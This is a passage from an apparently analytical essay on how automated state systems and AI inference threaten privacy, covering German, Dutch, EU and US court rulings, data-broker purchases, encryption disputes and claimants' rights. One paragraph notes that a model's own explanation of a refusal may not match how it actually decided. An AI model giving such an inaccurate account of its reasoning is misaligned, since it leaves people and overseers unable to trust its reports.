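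In every version, the system examines the records of all one million people, the great majority of whom have done nothing to prompt it. Even if the system never makes a mistake, this may be wrong in itself, depending on what privacy is for. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave an influential account of privacy's purpose in 1983.

### The German census judgment

West Germany planned a census for April 1983 that required everyone to answer questions on subjects such as religion, work and housing. Municipalities could use the answers to correct their population registers. Hundreds of thousands of people threatened a boycott, and the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the census two weeks before it was due. On December 15, the court upheld most of the questions but struck down the rules that let municipalities correct their registers and let officials pass certain data to other authorities.

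The court derived a new right to informational self-determination from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. It lets people decide, in principle, who uses their personal data and for what. The state can restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but only under a clear statute. It must collect no more data than it needs and must generally use the data only for the purpose the statute names. The census answers were for statistics, so officials could not also use them to check whether an individual had registered at the right address.

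The judges already observed that automated processing could join separate pieces of data into a more or less complete picture of someone's personality, which the person had no adequate way of checking. They concluded that no piece of data was trivial any longer, because its importance depended on what the state could combine it with.

They thought surveillance harmed democracy as well as the individual. People who expect the authorities to record their presence at a demonstration may stay at home. This argument holds even if the system makes no mistakes. Someone who fears that the state will find out about her politics has more to fear from a system that always identifies her correctly than from one that often confuses her with her neighbour.

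### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

Forty years later, the same court had to decide whether analysing data the police already hold is itself an intrusion. Police in Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir software, to search separate police databases at once and display connections between people, places and events. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet used it. Civil liberties campaigners supported a complaint by journalists, lawyers and activists, who pointed out that police files also contain witnesses, victims and people who had only reported a crime.

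The court struck down the contested powers in both states on February 16, 2023. It found that automated analysis can interfere with informational self-determination because the police reuse old data, sometimes for a new purpose, and because the analysis can produce new knowledge about a person. Since it can produce new knowledge, the analysis needs more justification than the fact that the police collected each record lawfully and are still using it for a permitted purpose.

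How strong a justification the police need depends on what data they use and what the software does with it. The Hesse and Hamburg laws allowed the police to analyse almost unlimited amounts of data by almost any method to prevent certain crimes. For such a serious intrusion, the court required at least specific signs of a developing danger to something particularly important, such as a person's life. A legislature could set a lower threshold if it restricted the data and methods enough. The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse use its own under strict conditions until the end of September 2023, to give it time to write a new one.

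The judges also saw learning systems as both valuable and dangerous because they can find patterns on their own, beyond those police officers already know to look for. A language model that reads case files could do this more freely than the software in Hesse, so under the judgment using one would generally require stronger reasons.

### The Dutch system with a secret model

A Dutch court reached a narrower conclusion about SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI combined data from several authorities, including records of work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and compared them with a risk model to produce reports on people who might be worth investigating. The government had used it only in neighbourhoods it considered troubled. Nobody told the residents that the system had analysed their data or flagged them.

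Privacy groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued, and on February 5, 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government would not disclose the risk model, partly because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not verify how the system worked, or whether it singled out people because they were poor or had a migrant background. It found that the law did not strike a fair balance between the benefits of detecting fraud and the intrusion on privacy.

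The government did not appeal, but the court based its ruling largely on secrecy and weak safeguards, so a government could answer much of the court's objection by publishing its model and having independent experts check it. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies and some private ones pool data in partnerships against crime and fraud.

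### Phone locations in the United States

American constitutional law starts from the moment the state obtains information. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime. For decades, under the third-party doctrine, courts held that people lost this protection for records they had voluntarily given to a company, such as a bank.

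In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that obtaining seven days of a person's phone location records is a search. Police investigating a series of robberies at electronics shops had obtained a suspect's records from his wireless carriers without a warrant, and the records placed him near the robberies. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed so much and a phone is necessary for normal life today.

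The Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them the movements of 19 users without names, then more detailed movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The more detailed data showed people going to private homes, a school and a hospital, so even without names, some of them could be identified by looking up who lived at those homes.

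The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that even one trip, such as to a psychiatrist or a political rally, can be private. She added that a short time limit means little if the police can pick any two hours from a complete record. Google's users had not really shared their movements, because recording them was part of how the service worked. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked why two hours of electronic tracking should need a warrant when an officer may follow a man on foot for as long. The best answer in the majority's reasoning is that an officer must choose whom to follow beforehand, whereas the database already contains every user's movements.

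The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Google has stored these records on users' devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such requests. But *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) points out that the police can make similar requests for data on everyone who searched for a certain phrase or typed a certain prompt into an AI system. The Court did not decide what limits apply to these requests.

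### Buying what the police may not demand

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that the authorities had forced a company to hand over. An agency can often buy similar data from a broker, a company that collects personal information, for instance from phone apps, and sells it. Courts have not squarely decided whether such purchases require a warrant, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026). *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) found that most of the government bodies that had considered the question regarded buying as a valid way around the Fourth Amendment. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the practice is legal as of November 2026.

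Nott's *The Constitution for Sale* reports that FBI director Kash Patel told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the bureau had resumed buying data in bulk. It is hard to establish how much the government buys. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that campaigns against the practice, cites an official working group's warning that nobody in the intelligence community knew exactly what it had bought or how it used the data. The intelligence agencies published their first report on the subject in September 2026, but federal law enforcement still discloses far less, according to *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026).

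Laperruque and Ringrose think *Chatrie* weakens the case for warrantless purchases. If people keep their privacy when an app records where they go, it makes little sense for them to lose it because the government pays for the data. This seems right, but the practice is secret, so few people can show that an agency bought their data, and a lawsuit could take years. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, also argues that the locations it buys carry advertising codes instead of phone numbers. That argument was never strong, and it is weaker when the people behind the codes are easy to identify.

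Congress could act faster. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a warrant, but an attempt to attach it to a surveillance bill in the Senate failed, according to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*. A new Senate bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, would ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. Montana closed the gap for its state agencies in 2025, by a unanimous vote according to the campaign group Demand Progress (2026).

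The federal proposals are now part of a dispute over Section 702, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. The law expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Reformers want any renewal to restrict data purchases as well. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen groups called such restrictions urgent in November because AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data and reveal their habits and beliefs.

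Agencies that bought commercial data once received huge tables that analysts had to search. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful tool it could use to surveil Americans. Anthropic claims that a promise to obey the law offers too little protection. This claim is most convincing for purchased data, because buying the data and analysing them can both be lawful.

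### Whether the limits reach inference

Rules about purpose work best against combining records from different agencies. If the parking office passes its permit records to the benefits agency, the purpose changes, and the census judgment requires a statute that allows it. But parliament can pass such a statute and describe the purpose as broadly as "preventing misuse of public funds".

The same rules put much weaker limits on what a system infers from a single file. The man with multiple sclerosis gave the agency his medical records so it could assess his claim. A system that reads them for that purpose might also infer that he is depressed, that his marriage is failing and that he probably won't appeal against a refusal. The agency would have collected nothing new, and it could say it was still only assessing his claim.

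The 2023 German judgment comes closest to filling this gap, because it treats deriving new knowledge from data as an intrusion even when the police hold the data lawfully. The right applies against every public authority, not only the police, so a benefits agency that profiled its claimants should have to justify the profiling separately from holding their data. It is unclear how much justification the agency would need, since a refused benefit is a different kind of harm from an armed raid.

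European Union law also covers some inferences directly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that made the authorities publish the names of certain people's partners. It held that a partner's name counts as sensitive data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. On that reasoning, the man's parking appeals could count as health data. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as a picture of a face, to infer someone's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans predicting, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, whether they will commit a crime. But these bans are narrow. The one on biometric data doesn't cover a system that infers a man's religion from his letters.

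American law limits inference least. *Chatrie* repeats the principle that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, so the constitutional test depends on how the police get the data. Once an agency lawfully holds the data, the Fourth Amendment has placed few limits on how it analyses them. In *Carpenter*, however, the Court rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search", because the police could deduce a man's movements from imprecise records. It also recognised that the effort once needed to follow people had helped protect their privacy. Language models similarly reduce the effort of reading and deduction, so a future court could decide that a sufficiently thorough analysis is itself a search, though no majority has yet done so.

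The objection to SyRI would weaken if a government used a well-tested model and published it. But more accurate systems would make the German court's concern more serious, because people may change their behaviour if they think the state might know everything about them. A legislature that wants its limits to last should therefore base them mainly on how much the state is allowed to know, and only partly on how often it is wrong.

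A state that limits what its AI systems may infer about people would still have to enforce those limits. Officials who join two databases usually leave a trace in a log, but a system that reads a person's whole file may infer their religion without recording the inference. Testing the system with altered files would expose the inference if it affected decisions about benefits, but would probably miss it if an agency used it only to choose whom to watch.

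## What individuals can do to protect their privacy from the state

The man with multiple sclerosis may wonder whether the benefits agency has worked out more about him than he told it. Under the GDPR he can ask for a copy of the personal data it holds on him. The agency generally has a month to answer and may not charge him. He would see his application, his medical letters and anything officials or software have noted about him, such as "possible undeclared partner". An inference about a person counts as personal data once somebody records it. But if the system drew the inference while reading his file and didn't store it, the agency has no record of it to send him.

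A person can also have wrong data corrected. This is simple for a date of birth but harder for an inference, because the records behind it may all be accurate. For example, an agency may infer that a man lives with a partner because a second car and a child are registered at his address. To show that the woman living there is his lodger, he may have to hand over the tenancy agreement and proof of her rent, which gives the agency more information about both of them. Correction therefore does more to protect him from a wrong decision than to protect his privacy.

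An authority can refuse or charge for an access request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive" (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The European Commission has proposed widening this exception to cover requests that serve purposes other than data protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would weaken a central tool for uncovering profiling and discrimination. The wider exception could also apply to a claimant who wants his file to prepare an appeal. The member states agreed on a narrower version on October 21, 2026. Under that version, a request could count as excessive if the authority proves "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The text is a negotiating position and may still change.

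### An explanation for a ten-euro contract

The leading judgment on explanations came from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, according to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs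 the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically deny people the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The same right applies when a public authority automates a decision, and it works fairly well with language models. Nobody can trace every step by which a model refused the man's claim, but the agency can run his file again with one thing changed. If the result changes when it removes his parking appeals, he learns that the system used them to judge his health. But the agency has to think of that test, and it may prefer to rely on the model's own explanation, which may not match how the model reached its decision.

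The right also does little for someone whom a system has merely selected for closer watching, since there may be no decision to explain. Enforcing it can be expensive too, and few people would do what the Austrian customer did over a phone contract. After getting a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, she had to go to another court to have it carried out.

### What a court can give

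De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares how legal experts from eleven jurisdictions would expect three invented cases to end. In one, a tax office demands more tax and a penalty for fraud. It gives no reason except an algorithm's result, although the taxpayer's income and tax were the same as the year before. In another, an algorithm flags an unemployed woman as a possible fraudster. She must prove that she is out of work or repay her benefit with a penalty, and most of the people it flags are not citizens. The answers for five countries show how uneven the protection is:

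| Country | Unexplained tax demand | Information about the fraud system | An association's chance of joining the fraud case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Court annuls it for lack of evidence and can set the right amount | Of little use if she cannot prove she was unemployed | Very low |
| France | Court can cancel or reduce the tax, after a complaint to the tax office | No source code, because of an exception for investigating offences | None for access to the code |
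| Netherlands | Annulled for lack of reasons, and the office may decide again | Statistics on the people flagged, but no risk model | Good |
| Italy | Annulled for lack of reasons | Data and criteria, through the court | Possible, if its interest is separate from hers |
| United States | Court could set it aside as arbitrary | Possible under due process | Good, if its members could sue themselves |

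The taxpayer has a strong case everywhere, because an authority that gives no reason or evidence for a demand can hardly defend it. The woman flagged for fraud has a much weaker one. A German court would let the agency reclaim the money without considering discrimination, though prosecutors would still have to prove any criminal charge. France has one of the most generous access laws on paper. It covers the criteria, their weights and the source code, but not where disclosure would hinder the investigation of offences. Dutch authorities keep risk models secret, as they did with SyRI, but they may have to release statistics on the nationality of the people flagged, which may be enough for her to show a pattern.

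The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to certain decisions. According to De Bellis, an exception for detecting financial fraud removes that right in cases like these. That interpretation may be wrong, because the exception appears in the act's entry on credit scoring, while a separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits.

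American claimants have used the constitution to win access to information about algorithms. Idaho refused to reveal how a program calculated disabled adults' benefits, citing trade secrets, and a federal court held that the refusal violated due process. The court also required the state to provide a person to help applicants challenge the results. De Bellis thinks a court would be less likely to find a violation if a system only flags people and lets them submit documents. In China, the authority would have to prove that its system was not biased, but Ferrari Zumbini reports in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that no citizen there has yet obtained information about a public algorithm through a court.

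People who win their cases may not receive much money either. De Bellis's third case concerns a heavily tattooed football supporter who is banned from stadiums after a police system marks him as a potential hooligan. Germany would compensate him only for the tickets he could not use. Italian and American courts could also award money for distress, but in Italy he would have to prove that the authority had been negligent in programming or checking the system.

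Police and security services can withhold much of the information that other authorities must disclose. Under the EU's rules on police data, a force may withhold a person's file, or decline to say whether one exists, if disclosure would endanger an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to review the matter, but it may report only that it has made the necessary checks. EU data protection law does not cover national security, and the American Privacy Act lets law enforcement bodies and the CIA exempt many of their records.

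A complaint to the regulator is free and needs no lawyer, and the regulator can demand documents that an individual would never see. It is therefore the best of these instruments for someone who has a suspicion but no proof. However, a complaint can take years, and a data protection authority usually cannot grant the benefit. The person also needs a reason to be suspicious. French decision letters must include a notice that can provide one, but the residents whom SyRI analysed received no such notice.

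### Encryption

Individuals can protect their messages without an authority's cooperation by using end-to-end encryption, which good apps offer for free. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries a message cannot read it or give the police a readable copy. Even an AI system that reasons better than any official cannot read the message unless someone breaks the encryption.

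Even when messages are encrypted, anyone who gets hold of either phone can read them, the recipient can pass them on, and the service may still record who wrote to whom and when. An AI system could infer an illness from the record of a year's calls to a neurology clinic without hearing any of them. Encryption also doesn't hide anything from the recipient, so when the man sends his medical letters to the benefits agency over a secure connection, the agency can read every page.

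Britain has made one form of encryption unavailable without banning it. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting encrypts iCloud files so that Apple cannot open them. The government served Apple with a secret order, called a technical capability notice, requiring it to remain able to access accounts, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting for British users. Singh reports in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that the government later dropped a broad version of the demand after American objections, then issued one limited to users in Britain.

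For almost two years the government would not admit that a notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on November 19, 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges have not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful and that a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, and that elected governments and judges should make such decisions instead of technology companies. This is a good argument for opening one suspect's account, but every British user lost the setting, including millions whom no judge had reason to consider.

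Apple's iMessage and FaceTime remain encrypted in Britain, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. But Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups, so it may be able to read messages stored in them.

The dispute in the European Union is about searching private messages for child sexual abuse. Companies may voluntarily scan unencrypted messages and report what they find to the police. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The legal basis lapsed on April 3, 2026, after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). A new regulation restored it in July until April 3, 2028, but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the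 CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

The EU is still negotiating permanent rules. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But a document leaked on December 1 showed that Ireland, which leads the talks for the member states, wanted to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the phone before encrypting it. Encryption would then no longer keep the content private. Parliament's negotiators want a judge to approve each search and searches to be limited to individual users and known images, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.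 The next round of talks is on December 8.

More than 600 scientists from 34 countries have urged the negotiators to reject general scanning. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they say that nobody can yet detect new images or grooming with error rates below a few percent. At a 2 percent error rate, a service that scanned 10 million innocent conversations would flag 200,000 of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove such images, replies that searching only individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse. Its technology chief has called common objections to scanning misconceptions.

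Better models may make fewer errors when scanning messages, but they also read more of the content. The preamble to the interim regulation, in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), states that scanning tools should not be able to deduce the substance of messages. A language model recognises grooming by understanding the conversation, so it is hard to see how one could comply.

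### Giving the state less to work with

People can also keep data on their own devices. A phone that translates a letter or sorts photographs without sending them anywhere leaves no copy with a company for the police to request. The owner may need a newer phone and has to accept a weaker model, and the police can still seize the phone. Google moved location histories onto users' phones, which it says put them beyond police requests. It made that choice for its users, few of whom would have changed the setting themselves.

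Pseudonyms and separate accounts are easy to set up and still work against a curious neighbour or employer. They are much weaker against a state, because AI agents can now identify many pseudonymous users for a few dollars each. Using separate email addresses hides the formal link between two accounts, but not the personal details they share, such as a rare illness, a dog's name and strong views on a football club. Revealing fewer of these details is safer, but it makes an account less useful for discussing the illness with other patients.

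Giving less data works best when nobody else has the missing fact. The man could leave his illness out of his parking appeals and lose some of them, but he has to tell the benefits agency about it because his claim depends on it. Tax offices require people to declare their income, and border officials can turn away foreigners who will not answer questions. Since 2019, applicants for most American visas have had to list the social media names they used in the previous five years, so they may have to disclose even a pseudonym that no agent could trace to them.

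Withholding information can look suspicious even where it is allowed. Suppose an agency's form has an optional question about who else lives at the address, and 50 of every 1,000 claimants have a partner they have not declared. If 25 of those 50 leave the question blank, and so do 95 of the other 950, a blank answer raises the chance of an undeclared partner from 5 percent to about 21 percent. A claimant who left it blank only because she values her privacy now looks about four times as suspicious as the average claimant. If half of the honest claimants also left it blank, the agency could infer nothing from a blank, but no individual can bring that about, so a law forbidding the question would protect her better than the right not to answer it.

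Other people's data can also reveal things about her. The school learned about the child at the man's address from the child's mother, and the man had no say in it. In 2018 California police identified the serial killer Joseph DeAngelo through DNA that distant relatives had uploaded to a genealogy website. The same method would work equally well on someone who had done nothing wrong and had never taken a DNA test.

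### Acting together

Groups can challenge a system that no single member could expose. Spain uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for an electricity subsidy. Ferrari Zumbini reports that Civio, a non-profit organisation, asked for the program's source code in 2018 and won in the Supreme Court in September 2025. Seven years is too long to wait for somebody who cannot pay the electricity bill, but other organisations can now rely on the ruling.

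A group can also compare many cases. A woman flagged for fraud knows only about her own case, but an association with 500 members flagged the same way can see whether most of them are foreigners. For this reason, De Bellis suggests widening associations' right to sue, as has gradually happened in environmental law. Robodebt is evidence for her view, since the class action achieved far more than individual tribunal victories had.

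Campaign groups can also bring cases in their own name. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes the complaint that the group, Liberty and two others filed in March 2025 against Britain's use of capability notices. The tribunal dealt with this complaint alongside Apple's when it confirmed that the notice existed. An ordinary iCloud user would have lacked the money and expertise for such a case, and could not have proved that a notice existed.

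Such groups can use public registers to find systems to investigate. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of their algorithms in 2020, and Spain requires authorities to publish their automated procedures with a description of the data and logic involved. The man can't learn from a register what a system inferred about him, but his lawyer may learn that the agency has a system for finding undeclared partners, which is enough to start asking questions. Police systems are again the main gap, because the AI Act's database of high-risk systems keeps those for policing, migration and border control in a section closed to the public.

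### Using AI to answer the agency

An access request may produce 900 pages, and until recently most claimants could do little with them. A language model can now find the one letter in which a doctor described a claimant's bad days, flag that officials ignored it when they refused his claim, and draft an appeal that cites the page. Using the model takes him less effort than any of the legal instruments used to, and it makes those instruments more useful.

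There is good reason to expect this to help, but little direct evidence from appeals against public authorities. Even the old chatbot in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues improved people's answers considerably. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had 60 American law students do legal tasks with and without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but their work was only slightly better. A claimant with no legal training has more to gain, but is also less likely to notice a mistake.

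Such mistakes have already damaged people's credibility. In 2023 a British taxpayer, Felicity Harber, appealed against a penalty and gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions that seemed to support her. An AI system had invented all nine. The tribunal accepted that she had not known this, but she still lost the appeal. Commercial services can mislead people too. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether its work matched a lawyer's, so the American consumer regulator made it pay $193,000. Today's models invent fewer cases, and a claimant can look up every case before relying on it.

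If many people send AI-drafted requests and appeals, agencies will need more staff or more AI to answer them. Some agencies will probably ask for wider powers to refuse requests. This makes it important that the member states' version of the GDPR reform requires proof of abusive intention, which a high volume of requests from many different people would not provide.

If the man uploads his file to a commercial chatbot, a company receives his medical history, and the police may be able to demand it from that company. Running a model on his own computer avoids this, and even a weaker model may be good enough to find one letter in 900 pages.
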